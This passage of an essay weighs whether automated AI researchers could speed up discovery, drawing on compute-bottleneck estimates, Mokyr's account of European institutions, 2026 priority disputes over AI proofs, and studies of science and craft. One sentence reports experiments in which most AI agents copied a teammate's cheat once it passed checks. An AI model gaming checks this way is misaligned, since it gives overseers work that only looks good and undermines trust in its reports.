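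Early attempts to design binders needed laboratory tests of 10,000 to 100,000 candidates. If every design has the same independent chance of success, a laboratory needs to test about 26 designs to be 95% sure of finding a binder when that chance is 10.9%, and about 10 when it is 27%. Computing has therefore replaced nearly all of the physical testing at this stage. The last few tests are still needed because nobody knows beforehand which designs will work. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* says that tests done only on a computer are often of limited value for judging protein models.

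Some difficulties have nothing to do with design. One of Anthropic's 16 targets clumped together in the test equipment, so the 120 designs for it gave no usable measurement. Turning a binder into a medicine also requires clinical trials to test whether it works safely in the human body.

### Can AI run the laboratory, or invent its instruments?

If physical experiments are the obstacle, AI might run them too. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* describes an automated laboratory in which GPT-5 chose experiments aimed at making protein more cheaply, using the contents of broken-open cells instead of living ones. Only two of the 480 plates of experiments it designed had fundamental flaws, and the best recipes included several ingredients it suggested.

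The cell contents and the DNA account for more than 90% of the cost of such a reaction. Automated biologists would still have to buy both, so a million of them could not run a million times as many experiments, though they could get more from each one by choosing it well.

Whether AI can invent new instruments is harder to judge. A large share of modern methods are software, which AI can write. Krauss and colleagues think AI that writes code and plans experiments might make new methods much easier to create, but their data stop in 2019 and can't test this. Physical instruments also need somebody to build them, find out why they fail, and rebuild them, as Ernst Ruska did with lenses for the electron microscope. Most of the inventors Krauss and colleagues studied noticed the limits of the old tool while using it. An AI that runs a laboratory could notice them too, but one that only reads papers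 would learn of them only after a scientist wrote them down.

The early inventions were cheap, which is encouraging because it suggests that a good idea mattered more than money. But most of the ten tools date from before 1960, and later versions can cost far more. Lawrence's larger accelerators cost a hundred times as much as his first, and the Large Hadron Collider cost billions of dollars. If most of the cheap instruments have already been invented, automated researchers will be left with the expensive ones.

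### Computing power as the instrument of AI research

AI research needs computing power as an instrument, though it doesn't need a wet laboratory. To test a new training method, a researcher typically trains one model with it and another without it, then compares them. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the computing used for experiments from the computing that runs AI researchers, and warn that a shortage of experimental computing could slow progress. A company that used its spare chips to run millions of automated researchers might have none left for their experiments.

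The effect depends on whether researchers and experiments are substitutes or complements. Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can make up for a lack of the other, as gas can replace coal in heating a house. They are complements if more of one is of little use without the other, like taxis and drivers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe research effort as

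F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here K is computing power for experiments, L is the number of researchers, human or AI, and γ is the weight of computing. F replaces R in the idea production function. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace the other. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

If computing and researchers have equal weight and a company multiplies its researchers by a million without adding computers, research effort rises about 250,000-fold when σ is 2 but less than doubles when σ is 0.5. With σ above 1, a software-driven intelligence explosion is possible whenever r is above 1, as before. With σ below 1, it would require a negative β, meaning that ideas become easier to find as they accumulate. But then a fixed number of human researchers would eventually set off an explosion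 too, which Whitfill and Wu think is implausible.

The estimate of σ comes from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to prices between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. The estimate is 2.58, which suggests that labour and computing are strong substitutes. At that value, a company uses about six times as much computing per employee when labour becomes twice as expensive relative to computing.

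But researchers may need some experiments close in size to frontier training runs, which produce the most advanced models. If those runs become ten times larger, experiments may have to grow tenfold to remain informative. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate, which counts the near-frontier experiments a company can afford instead of its raw computing power. Frontier runs grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, even as computing became cheaper. The second estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

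Neither estimate is reliable. There are only 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and the headcounts don't separate researchers from other staff. The companies don't publish how much computing they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of what they used for training, the reported ratio of OpenAI's spending in 2024. The number of frontier experiments a company could run therefore never changes in their data, and they concede that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate of σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated the price of computing differently. They describe this result as similar to the others, but it falls on the other side of 1, the threshold for whether an explosion is plausible.

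Chan and colleagues say the evidence on computing power is mixed. They accept that a software-driven intelligence explosion would not be possible if experiments had to grow in proportion to frontier training runs. Better algorithms alone would not solve this, because they make experiments and training runs more efficient by the same proportion, so a company could still run only the same number of frontier-sized experiments.

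The disagreement is therefore about how much researchers can learn from small models. They can sometimes learn a lot, as when OpenAI built a protein model for Retro Biosciences. It found that performance improved predictably with model size, so it could test ideas on small models before training the final version. But small experiments can also be misleading. Chan and colleagues mention the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which brings large gains with a lot of training but relatively small ones with little. A company that had tested it only on tiny models might have rejected it.

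Whitfill and Wu use a multiplier to account for learning from small models. If results from a model a thousandth the size carry over to the frontier, a company can run a thousand useful experiments with the compute needed for one at full scale. A fixed multiplier doesn't affect whether an intelligence explosion can happen. But AI researchers might get steadily better at predicting large-scale results from small experiments, and the number of useful experiments would then grow without new hardware. This seems to be the most plausible way around the compute limit, and automated researchers would have a strong reason to work on it.

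The estimates of r for AI software, between 1.2 and 1.9, come from years when companies were rapidly adding computers, so some of the progress credited to better software may have needed the extra hardware. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that r would then be lower once hardware stopped growing, as in a software-driven intelligence explosion. They note that the estimates could also be too low, for example because most leave out improvements made after a model's main training. Better figures would have to come from the AI companies, and Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making them report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems as researchers.

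## Did institutions make discovery pay, and which of them does AI have?

AI companies have little reason to publish such figures, since competitors would benefit most. Scholars in seventeenth-century Europe had far more to gain from publishing, because a discovery could make them famous and fame could help them find a rich employer. Some economists think discovery sped up because of better institutions, meaning the laws, customs and organisations that determine who gains from what. In *The Past and Future of Innovation*, the slides of his Nobel lecture, Mokyr (2025) calls institutions the main force behind Europe's intellectual progress between 1450 and 1750.

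Scholars disagree about which institutions mattered most. Douglass North and Barry Weingast stress secure property rights, the economic historian Paul David stresses the custom of publishing discoveries, and Mokyr stresses Europe's division into rival states that shared one community of scholars.

### Secure property after 1688

*Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) starts from the danger that a ruler will take what people have earned. A merchant who expects the king to seize his profits has little reason to invest. The king can promise not to, but he will be tempted to break the promise in a crisis, so it means little unless something stops him. North and Weingast call a promise that the ruler cannot easily break a credible commitment.

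England's early Stuart kings could not credibly promise to repay their loans. In 1617 James I borrowed nearly £100,000 in London at 10% for a year. At the end of the year he paid the interest but made the lenders renew the loan, and they did not get their principal back until 1628.

In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary. The Crown then needed the consent of Parliament, which represented people with wealth to lose, to change the terms of a loan. Parliament also set aside particular taxes to pay the interest on each new long-term loan. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, mostly to pay for a war with France. Interest on long-term loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to 3% in the 1730s. Lenders probably accepted lower rates on a much larger debt because they thought lending to the government had become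 safer. North and Weingast infer that other property had become safer too, noting that private lending and share trading also grew quickly.

The change took several years after 1688, and the government was still paying 14% on a loan in March 1694. It got a lower rate that year from lenders whom it allowed to form the Bank of England. The Bank would have had to stop its own payments if the government stopped paying interest, so the government could no longer cheat its old lenders and still expect new loans. These figures are good evidence that the government became a better borrower, but they show little about invention. North and Weingast admit that the data on general economic activity are too sparse for a major test of their theory.

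A bigger problem is that English productivity began to grow around 1600, almost a century too early for the reforms of 1688 to have started it. Bouscasse and colleagues allow that the reforms may have helped later growth. According to *1688 and All That*, a reply to North and Weingast, English property had been relatively secure since the thirteenth century. If so, secure property may still be necessary for growth, but it can't be enough, because England had it for more than three hundred years before productivity grew.

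The countries where most AI companies operate already meet this condition, so automated researchers don't need to supply it. Companies are borrowing and spending heavily on data centres that will take years to pay for themselves, which they would be unlikely to do if they expected the state to seize them. But North and Weingast argue that concern for reputation doesn't restrain a ruler whose survival is at stake, as in a major war, because future loans then matter much less. A government that thought automated researchers would decide a war might be tempted to take control of them, whatever it had promised investors.

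### Why scholars stopped keeping secrets

For most of history, people who learned something valuable about nature usually hid it. Alchemists guarded their recipes, guilds forbade craftsmen to reveal their methods, and merchants concealed new trade routes. By the early seventeenth century, many scholars were competing to publish first. David (2001), in *From Keeping 'Nature's Secrets' to the Institutionalization of 'Open Science'*, thinks the change came from patronage, the support that kings and nobles gave to scholars. He doubts that the new scientific method explains it, because scientists in company laboratories today use the same methods as university scientists and still keep their results secret.

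Patrons wanted scholars partly for useful work, such as designing guns and drawing maps, and partly for show. A useful invention is often worth more if rivals don't know about it, but a marvel adds nothing to a prince's prestige until other people hear of it. In 1610 Galileo named Jupiter's moons after the Medici, the ruling family of Florence, and urged the Grand Duke to send telescopes to other rulers so that they could see the "Medicean stars".

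The new science also relied on mathematics that few princes could follow, so a prince risked hiring a fraud. It was safest to rely on the opinion of other mathematicians, so scholars proved themselves to one another through letters, public challenges and contests, and patrons hired those whom their peers admired. Most patrons paid too little to employ a scholar exclusively, which gave scholars another reason to become widely known.

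Competition between courts improved the terms they offered scholars. In 1666, for example, the kings of France and Poland both made offers to the Florentine mathematician Vincenzo Viviani, and the Grand Duke of Tuscany kept him by making him court mathematician (Mokyr 2017, *The Market for Ideas and the Great Enrichment*).

Under this system, credit for a discovery went to whoever announced it first. Mokyr describes this rule, known as priority, as a form of intellectual property. It made secrecy risky, since someone else might announce the same discovery first. It also led to bitter quarrels, most famously between Newton and Gottfried Leibniz over who invented calculus. Credit mattered even to people who did not need the money. Robert Boyle, one of the richest men in England, was annoyed when others used his work without naming him.

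The Royal Society, which a group of scholars founded in London in 1660, made these customs permanent. Its motto, *nullius in verba*, means roughly "on nobody's word", and members were supposed to trust demonstrations rather than authorities. The French Academy of Sciences followed in 1666, and by 1793 there were about seventy more official bodies on the same pattern. David sees these academies as continuing an older tradition, since Europeans had already founded at least 700 learned societies in the sixteenth century, most with interests much wider than science.

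David's account plausibly explains why scholars published, but it does not estimate how much this sped up science. Openness should have raised λ, as cheaper communication does, and it also let scholars check a claim before building on it. David concludes that open science depends on inherited customs that the scientific method did not create and cannot repair if careless reforms damage them. An AI program can therefore follow the scientific method perfectly and still work for an owner who publishes nothing.

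### Why a divided Europe may have helped

Scholars who contradicted the Church or the ancient Greeks needed protection as well as pay. Mokyr, in *Creativity, Diversity, and Technological Development*, argues that Europe's political division made unorthodox ideas almost impossible to suppress, because a thinker in trouble with one ruler could move to another. Some thinkers were still punished. The Inquisition convicted Galileo in 1633 and confined him to his house for the rest of his life, but it had no power over the Dutch printer in Leiden who published his last great book in 1638.

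Division alone might have left each country with its own small scholarly community. In Mokyr's theory, the Republic of Letters prevented this by giving scholars a single audience across borders. According to a VoxEU column, its central rule was that anybody could contest any claim. Europe's universities at first condemned Harvey's account of the circulation of the blood, but later accepted it. German chemists replaced the Greek elements with another mistaken theory, that burning things released a substance called phlogiston. It lasted until the French chemist Antoine Lavoisier's experiments refuted it. Mokyr regards such corrections as a sign that the competition between ideas worked.

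According to Engelsberg Ideas' *Joel Mokyr's economy of ideas*, the claim that division sustained itself risks being circular, because it comes close to saying that Europe was divided because it was divided. Europe had also been divided for centuries before 1500, so Mokyr needs the Republic of Letters, and probably printing, to explain why division started to help when it did. He has measured how often creative people moved between countries, which shows that they could escape, but not how many discoveries depended on those moves. Division also brought terrible wars, and in his lecture Mokyr counts only 60 to 70 years between 1500 and 2000 in which Europe had no major one.

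### What teachers passed on

A new science also needs people to carry it on. Many historians thought England's universities contributed little, because their official curriculum had hardly changed since the Middle Ages. Others replied that the fellows, who did most of the teaching, lived and ate with their students and could pass on new ideas outside the curriculum.

In his doctoral thesis, *On the Shoulders of Science*, Koschnick (2023) tested this with the records of 111,242 students at Oxford and Cambridge from 1600 to the early eighteenth century. He matched them to a catalogue of works printed in Britain and used a language model to sort the titles into 47 subjects. He counted nine of these, including astronomy, chemistry and medicine, as the new science. He then calculated the share of each student's lifetime publications in each subject, and the same shares for the fellows at the student's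 college when the student arrived. The main estimates cover 1620 to 1720 and include only the 2,635 students who published something.

Koschnick compared how much each student published in different subjects. Suppose a college had fellows who wrote about astronomy but none who wrote about chemistry. If its students went on to publish relatively more on astronomy, the fellows may have influenced them. Talent or family wealth could explain this pattern only if it favoured one subject over another.

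When the fellows' share of publications in a scientific subject doubled, the students' share rose by about 3% at Oxford and 1% at Cambridge. This effect is small. At Oxford, it would raise the scientific share of graduates' publications from about 4.5% to about 4.7%. But few fellows worked on any given science, so their share could have much more than doubled. Koschnick estimates that raising it by five percentage points would have increased the students' scientific share at Oxford by about 13%, from 4.5% to 5.1%. He thinks the universities missed an opportunity by not hiring more such teachers.

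Students who already liked astronomy might have chosen colleges with astronomers. To rule this out, Koschnick used historical ties between Oxford colleges and regions, which arose partly because founders reserved scholarships for boys from their own home regions. He predicted each student's college from where the student came from, which the student could not choose. With this correction, the effect was 3.6%, close to the 4.2% he found for the same students without it.

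The English Civil War provided another test. After Parliament defeated the king in 1646, its officials expelled about half of Oxford's fellows for supporting him. They chose replacements based on their politics, mostly from outside the college, so chance largely determined which colleges received scientists. Doubling the new fellows' share of work in a science raised their students' share by 13% to 15%. Koschnick warns against generalising from this larger figure, which comes from a single decade and does not hold for similar fellows whom the colleges later chose themselves.

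Exposure to scientific teachers changed what students wrote about, but did not make them more likely to publish or lead them to publish more. The teachers therefore moved some research effort into young fields where ideas were probably easier to find, without increasing the total.

### Who gets the credit for an AI's discovery?

Modern scientists work under much the same rules of priority. Mokyr's lecture also lists rewards that did not exist in Newton's day, including Nobel prizes since 1901 and the Fields Medal in mathematics since 1936. Several disputes in 2026 show how badly the priority rules fit discoveries by AI.

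In September, OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work he had done with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, September 2026). OpenAI denies seeing the work. Buckmaster had also been using OpenAI's coding tool for the previous two months, and the company says his prompts could not have influenced its model.

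Newton could keep his calculus private for years, but a mathematician who works with a company's AI gives the details to a firm that may be trying to solve the same problem. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, the suspicion that a company's researchers can see customers' work could lead mathematicians to avoid the best tools or say less about unfinished work. Better contracts might solve this, for instance by letting an outside auditor confirm that a company's own researchers can't see what its customers type.

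The quarrel over Yang–Mills theory, which describes one of the basic forces of nature, concerned published work. In October, OpenAI released a proof that the theory makes mathematical sense. Five outside experts accepted the proof, but in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (November 2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues said that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work it rests on. Companies could correct this fairly easily by having experts trace the sources before publication. If they don't, people lose a reason to publish work that AI systems build on. Universities would also find it harder to decide whom to hire because, like the princes, they rely on a public record of who discovered what.

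### Checking and sharing

Princes needed mathematicians to judge other mathematicians, but proof-checking software such as Lean can now do part of the job. People still have to make sure that the statement the software checks means what mathematicians intended, and decide who deserves the credit. A computer had already checked the Yang–Mills proof when OpenAI released it, but experts still had to examine it.

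Most fields have nothing like Lean, which checks mathematical proofs by computer, so researchers often check a result by repeating the experiment. Boyle could show his air pump to the Royal Society, and another experimenter with enough money could build one. A chemist today can repeat another chemist's reaction. But hardly anyone can repeat an experiment that needs as much computing power as the largest AI models, even when the company describes it fully. Outsiders are therefore least able to check frontier AI research, which is where forecasts of an intelligence explosion most need evidence.

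David's distinction between useful and ornamental knowledge fits what companies choose to publish. A company publishes its AI's solution to a famous mathematical problem because the solution advertises the AI, much as Jupiter's moons advertised the Medici. A better way to train models is worth more to the company as a secret. *The Republic of Open Science* (David, 2014) describes open science and secret commercial research as complementary, each making the other more productive when the two are in balance. Automated researchers could upset this balance if most of them work for a few companies, because a larger share of research would then be secret.

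A simple calculation shows how much secrecy might slow progress. Suppose five companies of equal size each make the same discoveries without telling the others. If λ is 0.5, sharing everything and dividing up the work would make each company's technology improve about 2.2 times as fast. The true gain would be smaller, because companies do not duplicate each other completely and ideas already leak when staff change jobs. Sharing could also reduce the profits that pay for the research.

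Some secrecy has a stronger justification. By early December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had told the American government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography, the mathematics that protects private messages and bank payments. The National Security Agency asked both companies to pause this research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to a New York Times report that Digg summarised in *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research* (December 2026). The companies did not announce a pause. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, says the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. They say they have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards so that their models don't help anyone develop new attacks.

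That month, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* that researchers should disclose discoveries carefully but not slow their work, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Withholding details for a while seems reasonable, since publishing them would help attackers before the systems at risk are repaired. But a long delay would keep the findings from the outside cryptographers best able to check them and design replacements for those systems.

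### Who will train the next researchers?

AI companies can train a new model partly on an older model's output, which is a far more direct way to pass on knowledge than an Oxford fellow teaching a student. It might also pass on the older model's tastes and blind spots. Koschnick could detect the influence of particular teachers because Oxford had eighteen colleges with different fellows. If all later models were trained on one model's output, there would be no equivalent of another college from which a different interest could spread.

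The supply of human researchers may also shrink. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions (*Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, October 2026). About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all of them answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results.

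These answers concern expectations, which may change, and people who were worried about AI may have been more likely to respond. Even so, 70% is a very large share for such a short period. Training a mathematician takes many years, so a field that loses its students can't quickly replace them if it later needs people to judge what the machines produce. Mokyr worries about this kind of mismatch. Institutions have usually adapted to new technology, but slowly, and he doubts that they can keep up as change speeds up. He still thinks the conditions for innovation are better than ever, and in his lecture he calls AI "clearly a fabulous RA", or research assistant. The rewards he lists would work less well if AI made the discoveries itself.

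### Can a company do without these institutions?

Patents, prizes and credit for being first exist largely to persuade people to do research and publish it. An AI agent starts work when someone gives it a task, and does not need a salary or a professorship. A company that owns a million agents keeps whatever they find, so it can fund research from its own profits. It can let its agents read one another's notes and assign some of them to check the others' work. On this view, an AI company could have most of the benefits of the Republic of Letters inside its own data centres.

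The reply is convincing about motivation, especially for AI research, where a company can use its own discoveries at once. But agents still respond to rewards, because training teaches them what counts as success. In the experiments on cheating, most agents copied a teammate's cheat after seeing it pass. A company therefore has to reward good research rather than work that only looks good, the same problem the princes faced with mathematicians. The people setting the rewards at the company may not understand the work well enough to tell the difference.

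Internal review also can't fully replace outside review. A company has an interest in believing that its new drug works or its new model is safe, and AI checkers built from the same model as the AI researchers may make the same mistakes. Outside scientists have different interests and can gain a reputation by proving the company wrong, but only if it publishes enough for them to test its claims. The reply also leaves open who will pay for knowledge that helps everybody but earns its discoverer little, such as a better theory of how cells age. Companies have reason to leave much of that work to universities, whose future depends on the students now thinking of leaving.

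Protecting dissent would be the hardest function to replace. Viviani could threaten to leave for Paris, and Galileo's book could be published in Leiden, but an AI agent can't take its ideas to a rival company. A company can tell some agents to argue against the others, which may catch many errors, but the company still decides which arguments to act on and can retrain a model whose views it dislikes. Protection for unpopular ideas therefore has to come from outside the company, from competing developers and people who can run their own models. One condition for new knowledge in Mokyr's lecture is a market for ideas in which nobody has too much power. A software-driven intelligence explosion could threaten that condition if it put one company far ahead of the rest.

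## Did science and craft begin to feed each other, and does AI connect them?

Mokyr's market for ideas explains why European scholars produced more knowledge, but not how that knowledge came to improve pumps, engines and waterwheels. He argues that from about the mid-eighteenth century, people who knew why things work and people who knew how to make them began to improve each other's knowledge, and invention stopped petering out. This argument was central to the work behind his Nobel prize. If he is right, forecasters need to know whether automated researchers can supply both kinds of knowledge. A language model is trained on more scientific and engineering text than any person could read, but craftsmen never wrote down much of what they knew.

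### Two kinds of useful knowledge

Mokyr uses "propositional knowledge" to mean knowledge of how nature works, including scientific laws and plain facts, such as the height to which a pump can raise water. Prescriptive knowledge consists of instructions, such as how to build a pump, navigate a ship or breed cattle. People can follow instructions without understanding why they work. Brewers made beer for thousands of years without knowing that yeast was alive.

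Mokyr argues that invention tends to stall when people don't know why their techniques work, because they can only try variations and have no guide once the obvious ones have failed. Medieval Europeans invented the mechanical clock, and in the fifteenth century they learned to cast iron, but neither advance led to a lasting series of others. Wrong explanations could also mislead people. *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?* (Koschnick, 2025) gives the example of the old belief that nature abhors a vacuum, which implied that a suction pump could lift water to any height. Engineers were surprised when pumps failed above about ten metres.

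In Conversations with Tyler's *Joel Mokyr on Clans, Corporations, and a Culture of Growth* (2026), Mokyr says that Roman artisans and scholars never talked to each other, which he thinks helps explain why Rome had no Industrial Revolution. The philosopher Seneca noticed that a glass of water magnified whatever was behind it. The Romans had glass, and many must have struggled to read in middle age, but nobody made spectacles.

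When the two groups exchange what they know, a gain for one becomes a gain for the other. Mokyr says that such a loop may go on expanding forever. Whether it does depends on how strongly each group's gains improve the other's work. Suppose a 10% improvement in science makes technology 5% better, which improves science by another 2.5%, and so on, halving each time. Science ends up about 13% better and technology about 7% better. Growth continues without outside help only if each gain sets off another at least as large, and a weaker loop raises growth only for a while.

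Mokyr is optimistic because he thinks science makes later inventions easier, which amounts to a lower β. In the printed version of his Nobel lecture, which Conversable Economist's *Is Progress Sustainable* (2026) quotes, he accepts that growth from investment, trade or better institutions brings diminishing returns. Pessimists say invention does too, because the easiest inventions have already been made. Mokyr replies that science helps inventors reach the harder ones.

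Drug development is a hard case for Mokyr. CEIBS's *Will AI drive the next wave of innovation—or stall it?*, which summarises a speech he gave in Shanghai in March 2026, reports that the cost of developing a new drug has doubled about every nine years since 1950, a pace that raises costs about a hundredfold in sixty years. Biologists learned an enormous amount in that time. Stricter regulation explains some of the rise, but scientific progress clearly doesn't guarantee cheaper invention.

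### From the weight of air to the diesel engine

In Aventine's *What History Tells Us About the Promise of AI* (2025), Mokyr illustrates the loop with steam power. By 1648 Torricelli and Pascal had shown that air has weight. The German experimenter Otto von Guericke invented the vacuum pump, and Denis Papin, who had worked with Boyle, built a model engine based on these ideas. In 1712 the English ironmonger Thomas Newcomen built a full-size engine that pumped water out of a mine. Steam filled a cylinder under a piston, a jet of cold water condensed the steam, and the weight of the atmosphere pushed the piston down into the partial vacuum.

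Newcomen's engine turned less than 1% of the energy in its coal into useful work, because every stroke cooled the cylinder and the next load of steam had to reheat it. In 1765 James Watt thought of condensing the steam in a separate vessel so that the cylinder could stay hot. The chemist Joseph Black had explained to him why steam gives up so much heat when it condenses. Watt later said that Black's theory had not suggested the invention, but that Black's example of how to reason and experiment had helped him greatly.

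The engine then became a problem for science. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot asked how much work a perfect engine could get out of heat, and found that the answer depends only on temperature. In its modern form, Carnot's limit is

maximum efficiency = 1 − T_cold / T_hot

where the temperatures are in kelvin, which means degrees Celsius plus 273. An engine that takes in steam at 100°C and condenses it at 20°C can never turn more than 21% of the heat into work. At 800°C the limit is 73%. An engineer who knows this will try to make the engine run hotter, which nobody could have deduced from polishing pistons. Rudolf Diesel, who had studied the new science of heat, compressed air until it was hot enough to light the fuel. By 1897 his engine turned about a quarter of the fuel's energy into work.

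Mokyr concludes that the steam engine helped science more than science helped the steam engine. The exchange between science and craft could also be slow. About 250 years passed between Torricelli's tube and Diesel's engine, and more than a century between Newcomen's engine and Carnot's theory. Automated researchers could plausibly have worked out Carnot's theory much sooner, since he needed no laboratory, but people would have had to build the engines first.

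### Testing the loop with 286,000 title pages

One example can't show that such exchanges were common. Koschnick tested whether they were, using nearly 286,000 titles published in England or in English between 1600 and 1800, along with short descriptions of patents. English title pages averaged 55 words, so they work as brief summaries. He counted astronomy, mathematics, chemistry, applied physics and encyclopedias as propositional knowledge, and technical manuals, navigation, scientific instruments and patents as prescriptive knowledge.

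A language model trained on historical text measured how similar any two titles were. Koschnick then scored each title as

innovation = similarity to later titles in its field / similarity to earlier titles in its field

A title that scores 0.6 for the next twenty years and 0.5 for the past gets 1.2, which suggests that its field moved towards it. He also measured how closely each title resembled recent work of the other kind, compared with earlier work in its own field. If Mokyr is right, titles that borrowed more from the other kind should score higher on innovation, but only from the eighteenth century onwards.

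The results match this prediction. Before 1720, technical works that drew more on science were less innovative. Some proposed impractical devices, such as a burning glass for melting metal. After 1740, the relationship became positive in both directions. Technical works in 1760–1779 that drew twice as much on science scored 10.6% higher on innovation, and scientific works that drew twice as much on technology scored 8.3% higher. Among patents alone, those that drew twice as much on science scored 9.4% higher.

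Changes in writing style could have produced the same pattern, so Koschnick repeated the test with the 44 subject classes that belonged to neither kind of knowledge. None had as large an effect in 1760–1779. The main results also held after another language model rewrote every title in plainer English. These checks make style an unlikely explanation, but Koschnick stresses that the results are associations. An author who chose a subject just before it became popular would also score well, even if no one had learned from their work.

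The estimates also can't show whether the loop was strong enough to sustain itself, because they measure how innovative a work was when it borrowed, not how fast knowledge grew. In the estimates, the loop turned positive more than a century after English productivity began to grow, so it can't have started that growth. But it turned positive about seventy years before productivity growth sped up, so it could have contributed to that acceleration.

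Scientific theories could help engineers even when they were wrong. Eighteenth-century theories of water flow usually gave wrong predictions for waterwheels, but because the theories disagreed, engineers such as John Smeaton had specific claims to test on working models. Traditional wheels captured 30–40% of the water's energy, and the best new designs captured 60–80%. Koschnick's earlier thesis also found that patents closer to science were more innovative, and treated systematic measurement as central to that link.

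### Machines that would not have puzzled Archimedes

Many historians doubt that the first industrial inventions needed science. Donald Cardwell wrote that the new textile machines used no principles or materials "that would have puzzled Archimedes". Allen called the spinning jenny "not rocket science". Koschnick's results partly support this view, because he finds strong effects for engines, mining, metals, glass and pottery but no significant effect for textiles. Cotton was the most famous industry of the Industrial Revolution, so textiles are a serious exception to Mokyr's theory.

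Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2023) have a different answer for textiles, which is skill. In *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution*, they compared the 41 counties of England between the 1760s and the 1830s. Industry grew in counties that began with low wages and many skilled mechanics, while literacy, banks and nearby coal explained little. In an earlier version (2020), they accept that any competent carpenter could build a spinning jenny. Later machines were much harder to make. Samuel Crompton spent at least six years developing his spinning mule of 1779, and the mills that used Richard Arkwright's water frame hired so many clockmakers that an engineer in London complained of a shortage.

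They measured skill by counting the mechanics and toolmakers aged 60 and over in the 1851 census, since most of these men had learned their trade in the 1790s. This measure, wages in the 1760s and access to markets together explained 70% of the variation between counties in the share of men who worked in textiles in 1831. A county with 1% more skilled men had a textile share about 2% larger, and one with 1% higher wages had a share about 6% smaller. The wage result fits poorly with Allen's view that high wages encouraged mechanisation, although Allen was comparing countries.

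Textile mills might have attracted mechanics by the 1790s, rather than growing where mechanics already worked. To check, Kelly and colleagues used the price of a watchmaking apprenticeship in the mid-eighteenth century, which should have been lower where metalworkers were already plentiful. The estimates hardly changed. The sample is small, at 41 counties, but this is good evidence that the skilled workers were there before the mills.

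This is weaker evidence that science and craft fed each other, because a county could have excellent clockmakers and no scientists. It does show that ideas need people who can carry them out. Jacques de Vaucanson built an advanced lathe in France around 1750, forty years before similar machines in Britain and America, but nobody in France developed it. Watt had the same difficulty, and told a partner that the main obstacle to building engines was "always smith-work". He sold no full-size engine until 1776, partly because nobody could bore a large cylinder accurately enough before the ironmaster John Wilkinson built a machine for boring cannon.

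These skills mostly passed from person to person. Mokyr (2021) calls apprenticeship the main source of British technical skill. He thinks it worked better in Britain than in neighbouring countries because young men in Britain could choose their masters freely, while guilds on the Continent controlled training.

### Is AI an instrument or a researcher?

Mokyr usually describes AI as an instrument. He compared it to the telescope and the microscope in the Nobel Foundation's *Transcript from an interview with Joel Mokyr* (December 2025). He expects AI to transform physics, chemistry, biology and economics. He calls it "another tool for us to do research" in Marketplace's *Nobel laureate Joel Mokyr on innovation, AI, and humans messing things up*. But he told Aventine that it is "not going to create abundance", and that he would be content if it kept climate change, debt and ageing populations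 from making societies poorer.

The distinction matters for forecasts because one better instrument speeds up growth only for a while, whereas a workforce of automated researchers could keep growing. Mokyr's main argument against such a workforce, reported in Kulke (2026), *The Optimistic Economist*, is that AI cannot replace human intelligence because it lacks human feelings and drives, and so could not write a symphony out of unrequited love, as Berlioz did. That may be true, but finding a better battery material doesn't require such feelings. AI's solutions to famous mathematical problems in the autumn of 2026, after these interviews, also look more like the work of a researcher than of a telescope.

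Mokyr's worry about sameness is more persuasive. In July 2026 he said that AI "could go either way" for innovation, according to Tel Aviv University's *Prof. Joel Mokyr Returns to TAU for a Special Campus Visit* (2026). He said it will make knowledge easier to reach, but if the whole world relies on two or three systems, "we may all be bleating the same tones". He expects competition between AI companies to prevent this in the long run.

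### Walker's missing channel

In *A Second Industrial Enlightenment*, Walker (2026) applies Mokyr's framework to AI and concludes that better AI alone won't bring a lasting acceleration. The argument begins with AI's weakness at interpreting results. In October 2025 the research organisations FutureHouse and Edison Scientific released Kosmos, a system meant to do research without supervision. Its statements were 85% accurate when it analysed data and 82% accurate when it reviewed literature, but only 57.9% accurate when it interpreted what its results meant together. Walker argues that interpretation lacks the kind of quick check that helped AI learn mathematics and coding, because experts often disagree about what a surprising result means.

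AI will therefore be best at exploiting what people have already published. Published papers mostly report successes in well-explored areas, and thousands of researchers will search them with the same tools. Walker thinks new fields come from surprises in practical work. In 2020 engineers at a Toyota laboratory found that their solid-state batteries failed because pores formed at an internal boundary and started cracks. Existing theory had not predicted this. Researchers at Vanderbilt University revised the theory, which gave engineers better rules for designing batteries.

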